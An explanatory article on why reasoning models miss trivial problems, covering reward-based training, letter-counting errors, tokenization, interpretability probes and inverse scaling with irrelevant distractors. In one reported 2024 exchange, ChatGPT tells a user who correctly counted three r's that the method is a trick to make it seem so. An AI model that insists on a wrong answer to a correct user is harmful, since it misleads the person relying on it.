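# Why reasoning models fail on problems that people find trivial

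## Reasoning models and what counts as a trivial problem

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Their successors solve research-level problems in mathematics. Chatbots from the same companies have also miscounted the letters in a short word, lost track of two pieces of fruit when a question included irrelevant numbers, and advised people to leave their car at home when going to wash it. How to interpret these errors depends on which system made them and what counts as an easy question, but reports are often vague about both.

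### How a reasoning model differs from other language models

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a unit of text, often part of a word. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

Language models could write out steps before anyone trained them specifically to do so, and adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question raised their scores on complex problems. Reasoning models write out steps by default because of further training, most of which is reinforcement learning. In this process, the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the process in detail for R1-Zero, a first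 version of the model.

The training template told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and then give the answer. The text inside those tags is the reasoning trace. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a set of rules scored every attempt on two counts of equal weight: whether the final answer was correct (for a programming task, whether the code passed its tests) and whether the attempt kept to the format. The score $r_i$ of an attempt then became an "advantage" $A_i$ by comparison with the whole group:

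$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits on how much one step can change the model. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question follow the format and four reach the right answer. Those four get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every attempt's reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. The model therefore stops learning from questions it already answers reliably and learns from the ones it sometimes gets wrong.

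Neither part of this score depends on the content or length of the trace, so a detour of several thousand tokens that ends in the right number gets the same score as a short, direct solution. Even so, the traces grew longer throughout training, and accuracy rose with them. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over its steps. DeepSeek-AI had rewarded only mathematics, coding and logic at this stage, and reported that R1-Zero did less well at writing and general questions. The released version, R1, went through several more rounds of training to fix this.

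The general name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method does not use human judges and suits tasks whose outcome a program can check.

### Which system gave the answer

In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of its new flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 mathematics problems. The hardest questions of this kind take a specialist several days, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the set. On 15 September, Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* on a viral video from the same month, in which ChatGPT's voice assistant found three e's in "seventeen", which has four.

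The two results came from different models. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that the voice assistant runs on GPT-Live-1, an older model that can pass a question on to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. Viewers could not have known this, since the assistant had named GPT-6 as its underlying model. The mathematics score is OpenAI's own figure, and OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The score is also the best that the model reached at any effort setting, in a research environment that may differ from the ChatGPT that customers use. Progress on these problems has still been very fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier report, gave the record on the first version of the set as 13%, by GPT-5 Pro.

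A model's name may not be enough to show how it answered, because the same model can run with different settings. Thinking mode determines whether it writes a reasoning trace or answers directly. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning text that a user or developer allows the model or asks it to use. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, had to handle both settings differently for each company's models. They could switch thinking mode off in Anthropic's Claude models. With DeepSeek R1, they inserted an empty trace, after which the model went straight to its answer. They couldn't switch thinking off in OpenAI's o-series, so they could compare only its low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other models took budgets in tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096.

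Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the reasoning budget they requested and the length of the trace they got, so they plotted accuracy against the number of tokens the model actually wrote. A viral screenshot usually shows neither the budget nor the token count. It may come from a reasoning model at high effort, the same model answering directly, or a smaller model that the product chose for speed, and an error means something different in each case.

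### What makes a problem trivial

A trivial problem is one that nearly all people answer correctly, quickly and without special knowledge. Calling a problem trivial is therefore an empirical claim about people, and the evidence for it is a human baseline, the measured share of people who answer the same problem correctly.

Intuition is a poor substitute for measuring how people do on a problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, paid people on an online panel for correct answers to 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for school pupils. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, as is usual in testing. The panel averaged only 67% on these school-level questions, while ChatGPT 3.5, which predates reasoning models, scored 82%. A list of the questions ChatGPT failed, published without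 the human scores, would have looked like a list of trivial errors, even though a good part of the panel would have got some of those questions wrong too.

Many reports of trivial failures offer no such figures. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes its test problems as "easy (albeit tedious) for humans", which is the researchers' own judgement. The viral video has no baseline either. Sometimes this hardly matters, because we already know that adults can count the e's in "seventeen". It matters more when the questions are longer or odder, and then it helps to distinguish some of the things "easy" can mean.

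Some problems are simply easy. For example, "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?" takes a single step to solve and contains no distracting or misleading details.

Other problems consist of many easy steps. Malek and colleagues gave models a paragraph and asked how often each word on a list occurred in it. With one word and a short paragraph, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.95. With six words and a longer paragraph it scored 0.35, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, another reasoning model, fell from 0.95 to zero. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.95 or better in both conditions, but dropped below 40% on lists of three or more words once the paragraphs were more than ten times as long. The task had become "more tedious", in the researchers' phrase, but no more difficult. Their main explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability $p$, then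 all $n$ steps succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a model with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A tired person counting words in a long paragraph would also make mistakes, and without a human baseline nobody can tell whether the models do worse.

Other questions are easy but have misleading wording. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant material to the apple and orange question, such as statements about probabilities or fragments of computer code, while the correct answer remained two. Malek and colleagues edited famous puzzles so that the answer became obvious but the text still looked like the original. In one puzzle, there are chameleons of three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The original numbers, 13, 15 and 17, make this impossible.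 Changing the 13 to 15 makes it simple, because the two equal groups can pair off completely. A model that still gives the famous answer has been misled by the wording into answering the original puzzle, which is a different failure from giving up early or losing count.

Misleading wording also fools people, so the human baseline for such an item may be lower than its author expects. An item can also be both long and misleading. Malek and colleagues shuffled irrelevant sentences into a long chain of steps in some of their arithmetic stories, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a wrong answer came from the length or from the irrelevant material.

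### Jaggedness and difficulty concordance

Jaggedness is unevenness of ability across tasks, especially strength on tasks people find hard alongside weakness on tasks they find easy. The observation is much older than language models. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces it to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. Moravec was comparing games with the physical world, but a chatbot that can prove a theorem and misspell a word is uneven within written language, where these systems are supposed to be strongest.

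Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model fails more often on items that people find harder. When concordance is high, people can guess where the model will make errors. In Dreyfuss and Raux's test, ChatGPT 3.5 showed no concordance, since whether it got a question right did not correlate with the share of people who did.

A model's abilities can be very uneven without causing trouble if its users know the pattern. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of anything else, and neither fact surprises anyone. People tend to judge a chatbot by what they know about other people. Someone who can do research mathematics can certainly count letters, so a chatbot's success on a hard task seems like evidence that it can do all the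 easy ones.

Several experiments have found people reasoning this way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after they have seen evidence that they do not. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict ChatGPT's answers. As tasks got harder for humans, the predicted accuracy fell about half as steeply as it did in predictions about a human, though ChatGPT's actual accuracy did not fall. They then had 117 people assign tasks one at a time to a human or an AI and see each result. The AI was worse on the easy tasks (66% correct against 78%) and far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy tasks to the human and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of those who had dealt with a chatbot presented as human-like still chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% when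 the same AI was presented as a plain black box.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then let them bid for the chance to use it. People bid less when the tool made more errors, but which diagrams had the errors made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference within the range of chance, although the researchers had predicted a clear gap. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so the easy and hard ones differed little in difficulty. Participants also saw them in order of difficulty, which makes a pattern easier to spot than in everyday chatbot use, where questions come in no such order.

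## Counting the letters in a word

The best-known chatbot failure on a trivial problem is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but in the summer of 2024 the leading chatbots often answered two. Chatbots have made similar mistakes with other words every year since, including a few by models that write a reasoning trace.

### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

*AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gathers examples from the last week of August 2024. In one, from *Inc.* magazine, a user split "strawberry" into parts and counted the r's in each. ChatGPT answered that this was a clever way of making it seem as if there were three, but that the word still had two. The author John Scalzi complained that a chatbot would accept the right number after some argument, then give the wrong one again when he repeated the question in the same conversation.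 These models predate o1 and answered without a reasoning trace.

The press was also reporting that week on an OpenAI project called Strawberry internally, and the blog's author wondered whether it would enable chatbots to count. The project led to o1, released by OpenAI in September 2024, which did count letters well.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users soon posted screenshots in which ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. ChatGPT sent each question through a router, a program that chose between a reasoning model and a smaller, faster one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a broken router had made GPT-5 look worse in these tests than it was.

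One blogger checked this by asking ten models through a programming interface instead of the ChatGPT app. Each model got the "strawberry" question 100 times. Nine were right every time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. In 274 further trials with "blueberry", most models were again right every time, including several that wrote no reasoning trace. The clear exception was GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning. It had been perfect on "strawberry" but was often wrong on "blueberry", even through OpenAI's own programming interface, so a broken router cannot have been the whole explanation.

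A reasoning trace helps only if the model uses it to count, and some wrong answers in the same test came from reasoning models. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote in its trace that the likely answer was one, without spelling the word. Gemini 2.5 Pro's displayed reasoning put one b at the start of the word and two in the middle, also without going letter by letter.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users promptly tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one got the answer 1. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple…* (2026), the site's AI editor reports that GPT-5.5 gave him the right answer for "strawberry" but answered 2 for "cranberry". He does not say which thinking setting he used.

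In May, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, were reported to miscount letters. Divya (2026), in *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*, lists answers that gave one f in "Google", two m's in "Gemini" and one o in "Gmail". Google called counting within words a "known challenge" for language models and said it was working on a fix. Landymore describes the voice assistant that, in September, counted three e's in "seventeen" even after correctly spelling the word aloud with all four.

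The 2024 errors and those of GPT-5 Chat therefore came from models answering without a reasoning trace, and the "seventeen" error came from the older voice model. Nobody outside the companies can tell what produced the "cranberry" and Google errors.

### How tokens hide the letters

A language model never receives the letters of a question. A program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The split differs between models, and "strawberry" may become "st", "raw" and "berry". For each number, the model looks up a list of learned values, the token's embedding, and computes only with those values. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can know this only if it learned it from its training text, for instance from passages that spell words out.

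If the model has to answer at once, it must recover from its stored values that "st" has no r, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, add these up, and turn the sum into a word. It must do all this while predicting a single token, without writing down any intermediate steps.

Now suppose the model spells the word first, writing s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. Each letter becomes a separate token that the model can read back. It can then go through the letters with a running count, which reaches one at position 3, two at position 8 and three at position 9. The model now only has to spell a common word and add one for each r, and each step needs only the current letter and the previous count, which are both already in the text.

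A model writes from left to right, so a spelling that comes after the number cannot have influenced it. In the "blueberry" test, GPT-5 Chat often gave the number first. Sometimes spelling the word then led it to correct itself from three to two. In other answers it changed the spelling to fit the number, in one case producing "blueberrby". The voice assistant failed at a later step. It spelled out all the letters of "seventeen" but gave a total without keeping a count alongside them.

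### Why tokenization is not the whole explanation

Hidden letters are not the only problem, because models still miscount when the letters are shown separately. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) drew 500 words from a standard word collection and asked nine models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether a given string is part of it, how long it is, and how many distinct letters it has. On the first question, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and the eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. They also changed the tokenization so that each letter became a separate token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

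Xu and Ma also tested two other popular explanations and found little support for either. One is that models see too little text written letter by letter to handle it at all. But when models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, writing the reviews as single letters lowered accuracy only slightly, and it stayed far above chance. The other is that models struggle with words that have many different letters. The number of different letters made no clear difference, but accuracy fell steadily once words reached ten letters.

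They concluded that tokenization is not the cause. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because separating the letters removes only part of the difficulty. A model that must answer directly still has to find the matching letters and count them without writing anything down, which gets harder as the word gets longer.

There is also good evidence that tokens do matter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on counting the characters in a string and other spelling tasks. Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters of matching lengths. Tokenizers fit about 3.2 characters into each token of English, against 1.9 for the random strings. Of 197 comparisons between English and random inputs across models, tasks and settings, 25 showed a statistically significant gap. The random strings were easier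 in 23 of those 25, though they should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the problem. Gemma 4 31B, for example, counted eleven letters in "undeclared" instead of ten, and its tokenizer had split the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

The other 172 comparisons showed no significant gap, so the effect of tokens is real but far from universal. Larni and colleagues also sorted the English words by how many tokens each one took up. Without thinking, accuracy on word length was 97.7% for one-token words (43 of 44) and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This pattern is hard to interpret because words that need six tokens are also long and rare. The models also did best on the one-token words, even though the letters in those words are the best hidden.

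*Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) raises a doubt about the usual explanation, and that last result fits it. "Strawberry" is a very common word, so its tokens should be familiar to any model, however the tokenizer splits it. A model may well have learned the spelling of familiar tokens. If so, the question is why it still miscounts the letters.

### Letter information that does not reach the answer

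Several interpretability papers from 2026 address this question by examining the values inside a model as it computes. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among one, two and three, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Most Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" nearly every time, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

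Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that each learn to predict how many times the letter occurs from the model's internal values at one layer. They tested each probe on words it had not seen in training. The probes could recover information about the letters from the early and middle layers, even though the model's final answer was often wrong.

To find where the right answer got lost, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a clean prompt ("The number of a's in apple is") and on a corrupted one with a different word ("The number of a's in ada is"). For each run they computed $\Delta$, the model's raw score for the clean prompt's correct number minus the average score of the two strongest wrong numbers. They then copied the internal values of a single component from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured what share $R$ of the difference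 came back. With $\Delta_1$ for the clean run, $\Delta_0$ for the corrupted run and $\Delta_*$ for the corrupted run after the copying, the share is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_* - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and copying one component raises the corrupted run to 0.5. That component has restored half of the difference. A fraction of zero means the component contributes nothing, and a negative fraction means it pushes the model away from the right number. Datta and colleagues found such harmful components in the last layers, mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the final two. Models of up to nine billion parameters (learned values) showed the same pattern as the smallest. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar effect in lists that repeat one word several times.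 A probe could recover a nearly exact count from the model's internal values, but a late block then overwrote it.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about concluding that the model knows the answer but fails to express it. Long words tend to contain more r's than short ones, so a probe that has picked up only the length of the word can predict the count better than chance. Across 16 open-weight models, the researchers compared each probe with simple predictors that used only features of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On the counting tasks, the probes beat these predictors only when the researchers chose examples where such shortcuts didn't help. The paper also notes that Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks because they argued that their choice of training and test words already ruled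 out memorization.

A more specific result survived these checks. Acharya and colleagues examined the models' internal values for a word in a sentence that contained no question about it, and found information about its first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models. About 70% of this information was already in the token embedding. When the prompt included a question about the word, a second signal appeared in the late layers, and it grew with the size of the model. With the last letter, for example, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had less information at the point of answering than in the word itself, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had more. The models had almost no usable information about word length in the word itself and worked it out only when the question required it.

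This helps to explain why larger models do better than smaller ones when they answer without reasoning. In the SyntaxBench word-length task, the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5 scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% without a thinking mode or room in the required output to spell the word. The interpretability studies only cover small models that answer in one step, so they don't show what happens inside a large reasoning model. But they suggest that much of the spelling is already available inside the model, in which case a reasoning trace would help by writing it out one letter at a time.

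### What happens when models reason first

Xu and Ma tested this directly in 2024, with models that had no reasoning training. They compared asking for only a number with asking for steps first. In some runs the model drafted and revised its answer, and in others they took the majority answer from several attempts. All these methods raised accuracy substantially over asking for only a number, and GPT-4o came close to 100% on the four tasks. Showing the models worked examples gave mixed results. Extra training in mathematics did not help. Models with extra training in programming had the skill but did not apply it when the question came in ordinary words, though they solved it perfectly when asked for a Python program.

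Counting a letter across a whole paragraph may take much more work in the reasoning trace than counting it in a single word. Malek and colleagues gave seven models paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked how many times a given character occurred. Each model got 20 questions per paragraph length and five attempts at each question. They measured performance with pass@5, which conventionally counts a question as solved if any of the five attempts is right.

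| Model | Reasoning trace | Shorter paragraphs | Longer paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 or less |

The best and worst models in this table are both reasoning models. R1 did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran with thinking off, and Google's thinking model did no better than its ordinary one. R1 could count in principle, since it had done well when asked how often a single word occurred in a short paragraph.

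Two things make the letter version harder. A word usually matches one token or a few, while a letter appears inside many different ones. A common letter may also occur dozens of times in a paragraph, where most words occur once or twice. Errors add up over that many letters. At an error rate of 2% per letter, a model gets through 250 letters without a mistake in fewer than 1% of attempts, and at least one of five attempts succeeds only about 3% of the time. At 0.1%, five attempts almost always include a correct one. So a fairly small difference in reliability per letter could explain the wide gap between o1 and R1. Malek and colleagues' scores are not enough to tell whether it does, or whether R1 just didn't spell the paragraph out.

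SyntaxBench allows a closer comparison because it tested two models with thinking on and off. On the word-length task with English words, thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 96.5% to 100% and left Gemma 4 31B's at 94.5%. On palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples. Nearly all of the loss came from true palindromes that the model no longer recognized. Without examples, thinking raised its palindrome score from 91.9% to 95.5%.

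Larni and colleagues suggest that on tasks a model has already mastered, the reasoning trace mostly adds opportunities for error. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the trace's effect, because switching thinking on also changes the prompt format and the output length they allowed. But users who switch thinking on change those things too, so they would see the combined effect.

No amount of thinking solved their hardest task, which was to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four worked examples in the prompt, the best score was 6.75%, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and no other model reached 1%. A person could do the task by counting patiently. It requires an exact count over thousands of characters, which is the paragraph problem at a larger scale.

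Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far models can count when spelling plays no part. They gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter a separated by commas, and lengthened the strings until the models no longer usually gave the exact count. The median model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, reached 317. Across 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, the median change from turning it on was zero, though reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can tie its running count to a particular letter in a spelled-out word, but in a row of identical a's, a note like "23 so far" doesn't show where item 24 begins. They assert that a person with a pencil has no such limit, which seems right, though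 they did not test any people.

### Whether companies fix the word or the problem

Each episode has led people to suspect that companies teach their models the answer to the famous question without fixing the underlying weakness. After "cranberry", TechRadar's editor suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the solution for particular cases. The "blueberry" test fits that suspicion, since GPT-5 Chat answered the famous question correctly all 100 times but made mistakes on "blueberry".

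Uneven results across similar words don't on their own show that a model was patched, because they appeared before there was anything to patch. In August 2024 a reader of Language Log commented that a chatbot that failed on "strawberry" got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. "Raspberry" also has three r's, so the chatbot wasn't just answering two for every word. Models that answer in one step seem to do better on some words than others for reasons unrelated to how famous the words are.

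A model can also learn the famous answer without anyone intending it. Since 2024, many web articles have explained that "strawberry" has three r's, and developers train new models on web text. A model trained on these articles can repeat the answer without counting the letters. Users can't tell this apart from a deliberate patch.

Screenshots are also weak evidence because people post the funny ones. Suppose a chatbot gets "cranberry" wrong one time in 50. If 10,000 people try it, about 200 will have a wrong answer to post. Testing "strawberry" and "cranberry" 100 times each, on the same model with the same settings, would be far better evidence than any number of viral images.

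The benefits of broader training on letter questions may not spread far either. Xu and Ma trained the Llama 3 model on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, with the reasoning written out in each answer. Its score on new questions of this kind rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its score fell from 57.8% to 35.0% on counting the distinct letters in a word, and from 74.6% to 64.4% on word length. Training on distinct letters instead raised the distinct-letter score to 87.2% but cut the word-length score to 39.4%. So a company could train its model on thousands of words and improve letter counting in general, yet make the model worse at closely related questions that the company hadn't thought to include.

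Still, the general problem seems to have shrunk. In Xu and Ma's test, the open models of 2024 got the length of a word right between 26.0% and 74.6% of the time. In SyntaxBench, three open-weight models with 27 to 31 billion parameters got it right for between 91.5% and 96.5% of English words with thinking off. Both teams drew their words at random from the same collection, so a few viral words can't explain the improvement. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differed and the newer models got four worked examples. The newer models were also right at least 96.8% of the time when asked whether a given letter occurs in an English word, the kind of question Google's summaries got wrong when they said there was an f in "Google".

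To show that a company had patched a single viral word, a tester would compare it with words that never went viral but match it in length, number of target letters and how the tokenizer splits them. "Corridor" and "carrier", for example, have three r's like "strawberry", and a longer list could match the other features too. The tester would ask about each word many times with thinking off, since correct counting in the reasoning trace can hide the difference. A model with a general ability to count letters should do about equally well on all the words. A model that has only learned the famous answer should do much better on "strawberry" than on the rest, and should also make mistakes when the question changes slightly, such as to the number of a's in "strawberry" or the number of r's in the misspelling "strawberrry".

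Testing the same list on a version of the model from before the word became famous would show whether the word was patched or had always been easy. A patch should raise the score only on the viral word, while a general fix should raise scores across the list. Even a clear jump on one word would not show whether someone had added the answer to the training data on purpose or it had come in with text from the web. Only the company's training records could settle that.

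## Counting two objects among irrelevant numbers

When a question contains irrelevant numbers, reasoning models sometimes fail to count an apple and an orange as two fruits. The task doesn't involve letters hidden by tokens or a long count in which errors can build up. In July 2025, Gema and colleagues reported that several models got more of these questions wrong when they reasoned for longer.

This effect is called inverse scaling in test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For a reasoning model, it grows with the length of the trace. More test-time compute usually helps, but in inverse scaling, accuracy falls as the trace gets longer.

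### The questions

One prompt that Gema and colleagues published starts with "You have an apple and an orange" and adds that you are not sure what type they are. It then mentions a friend's riddle, which gives a "61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange". It ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is 2, regardless of the probability.

The first sentence of each question names two things, such as a cat and a dog or a fork and a spoon, and the last asks how many there are. Between them are one to five distractors, pieces of text that don't affect the answer. Numerical distractors are statements about probabilities or quantities. Code distractors are short Python snippets, such as loops, that look like another way of doing the count. The researchers generated 2,500 questions with each kind, 500 for each number of distractors.

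The answer is always 2, so a program that printed "2" every time would score 100%. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well a model counts. It measures how often the extra text distracts the model from an answer it could get from the first sentence.

### Set budgets and free samples

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, they set a reasoning budget by including in the prompt an approximate number of tokens, up to 16,384, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". They turned thinking off for a budget of zero, and for OpenAI's models they used the three available effort levels instead of token budgets. They ran each budget three times and compared average accuracy between budgets.

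In the other set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention a budget. The model answered each question five times, and the traces varied in length because a model picks its tokens partly at random. The researchers sorted each question's five traces from shortest to longest, then calculated accuracy across all questions for the shortest traces, the second shortest, and so on. Every question contributes one trace to each group, so hard questions are not overrepresented among the long traces.

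### Results by model

With numerical distractors, all nine models tested scored close to 100% when they reasoned little or not at all. The table shows how accuracy changed for five of them as their reasoning traces got longer. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B are open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba.

| Model | Numbers, set budgets | Numbers, free samples | Code, set budgets | Code, free samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
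| Claude Opus 4 | falls from near 100% to 85–90% | falls by a similar amount | falls from near 100% to about 80% | falls, but less |
| DeepSeek R1 | no clear trend | falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors | stable | nearly stable |
| o3 | stable near 100% | falls slightly | rises, from a lower level | rises with one distractor, mixed with more |
| Qwen3-32B | rises, then levels off | falls | falls | falls slightly |
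| QwQ-32B | rises, then levels off | falls | stable | stable |

Anthropic's models were the most consistent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got worse with longer reasoning even when the question had only one numerical distractor, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse only when there were several. R1 had the largest drop, but only in the free samples.

On the numerical questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 hardly changed as it reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues point out that o3 also wrote shorter traces there than Opus 4 or R1, so its accuracy may have held steady partly because it didn't reason for long enough to go wrong. With code distractors, o3 improved with longer reasoning but still scored below Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had declined.

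### A trace that passed the right answer

A published trace from Claude Opus 4 shows an example of the decline. The question described a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that the games came from abroad and a 61% probability about who had given them. It also included a friend's opinions that there were probably no more than 38 games and that the number was probably divisible by 2.

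With thinking off, the model listed these facts, added one board game to one video game and answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it also reached 2 early on and wrote that it was probably overcomplicating the problem. Then it returned to the percentages and treated their precision as a hint. It arrived at 26 because 13 times 2 is 26, which is even and below 38. Later it went back to 2 and dropped that answer again. Its final answer was 26, which it justified partly by arguing that the word "calculate" meant it should use the numbers.

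The correct reply also contained reasoning, because a model with thinking turned off produces no trace but can still write steps in its answer. This example therefore compares a few lines of working with a very long trace.

Gema and colleagues found that, with or without a set reasoning budget, the models got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models also tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt. This habit helps on competition mathematics, where nearly every number in a problem matters. Training on such problems may have strengthened it, though the experiment didn't test where the habit comes from.

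### Trivial questions framed as famous paradoxes

The researchers also suspected that familiar wording leads a model to treat a question as hard, so they tested this with 812 trivial questions that resemble well-known paradoxes. One is based on the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The question describes a room of n people, gives a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. According to the researchers, Google DeepMind put a question like this on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out applicants who used a language model.

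Of the 812 questions, 92 had no distractors, and the rest had one, three, five or seven. In the set-budget runs, Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with longer reasoning. Their responses often began by naming the paradox and then applied its complicated solution.

More distractors tended to raise accuracy in these runs, the reverse of the main test, and o3 gained the most. The researchers' explanation is that o3 did poorly when it recognized the paradox and attempted the famous solution, and that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 more often answered the question asked.

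This fits the numbers, but the evidence is weaker for o3 because OpenAI does not show its full traces. The researchers could see the paradox named in the traces of Opus 4 and R1, but they had to infer from o3's scores that it recognized the paradox. A more direct test of the same tendency uses famous puzzles edited to make their answers obvious.

### Tests that showed no decline

Irrelevant text does not always have this effect. Gema and colleagues also added remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception to the fruit questions. Accuracy stayed close to perfect at every length, dropping by at most about two percentage points. One of these distractors even included a wrong total, in a claim that 90% of models agree with a user who thinks there are four items.

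The researchers suggest that models can set aside material from an unrelated subject. Another possibility is that distractors do harm when they give the model something to calculate, such as a probability to multiply by or a loop to run. A remark about the essence of an apple gives it nothing to calculate.

Accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic tests either. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 four sets of school word problems, including GSM-IC, whose problems contain an irrelevant sentence. From GSM-IC they used only the hardest problems, in which that sentence is on the same topic as the question and includes a plausible number. Accuracy barely changed with the reasoning budget.

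However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems, less than on the fruit questions. Larger budgets did not make them overthink ordinary arithmetic, so the result cannot show how overthinking would affect their accuracy on it. The distractors also differ. According to the paper, GSM-IC's are simple facts, while the paper's own are often harder than the question itself.

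They also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or raised it, so a task that is harder for larger models is not necessarily harder for models that reason longer.

In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely removed the problem. The model could check its theories against these examples, whereas the fruit questions come with no such examples.

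### Confusion as a cause of both length and error

The free samples do not show that length causes errors, because a model that gets confused on a particular attempt may both write more and get the answer wrong. Ranking five attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the cause, but not confusion that affects only some of the attempts.

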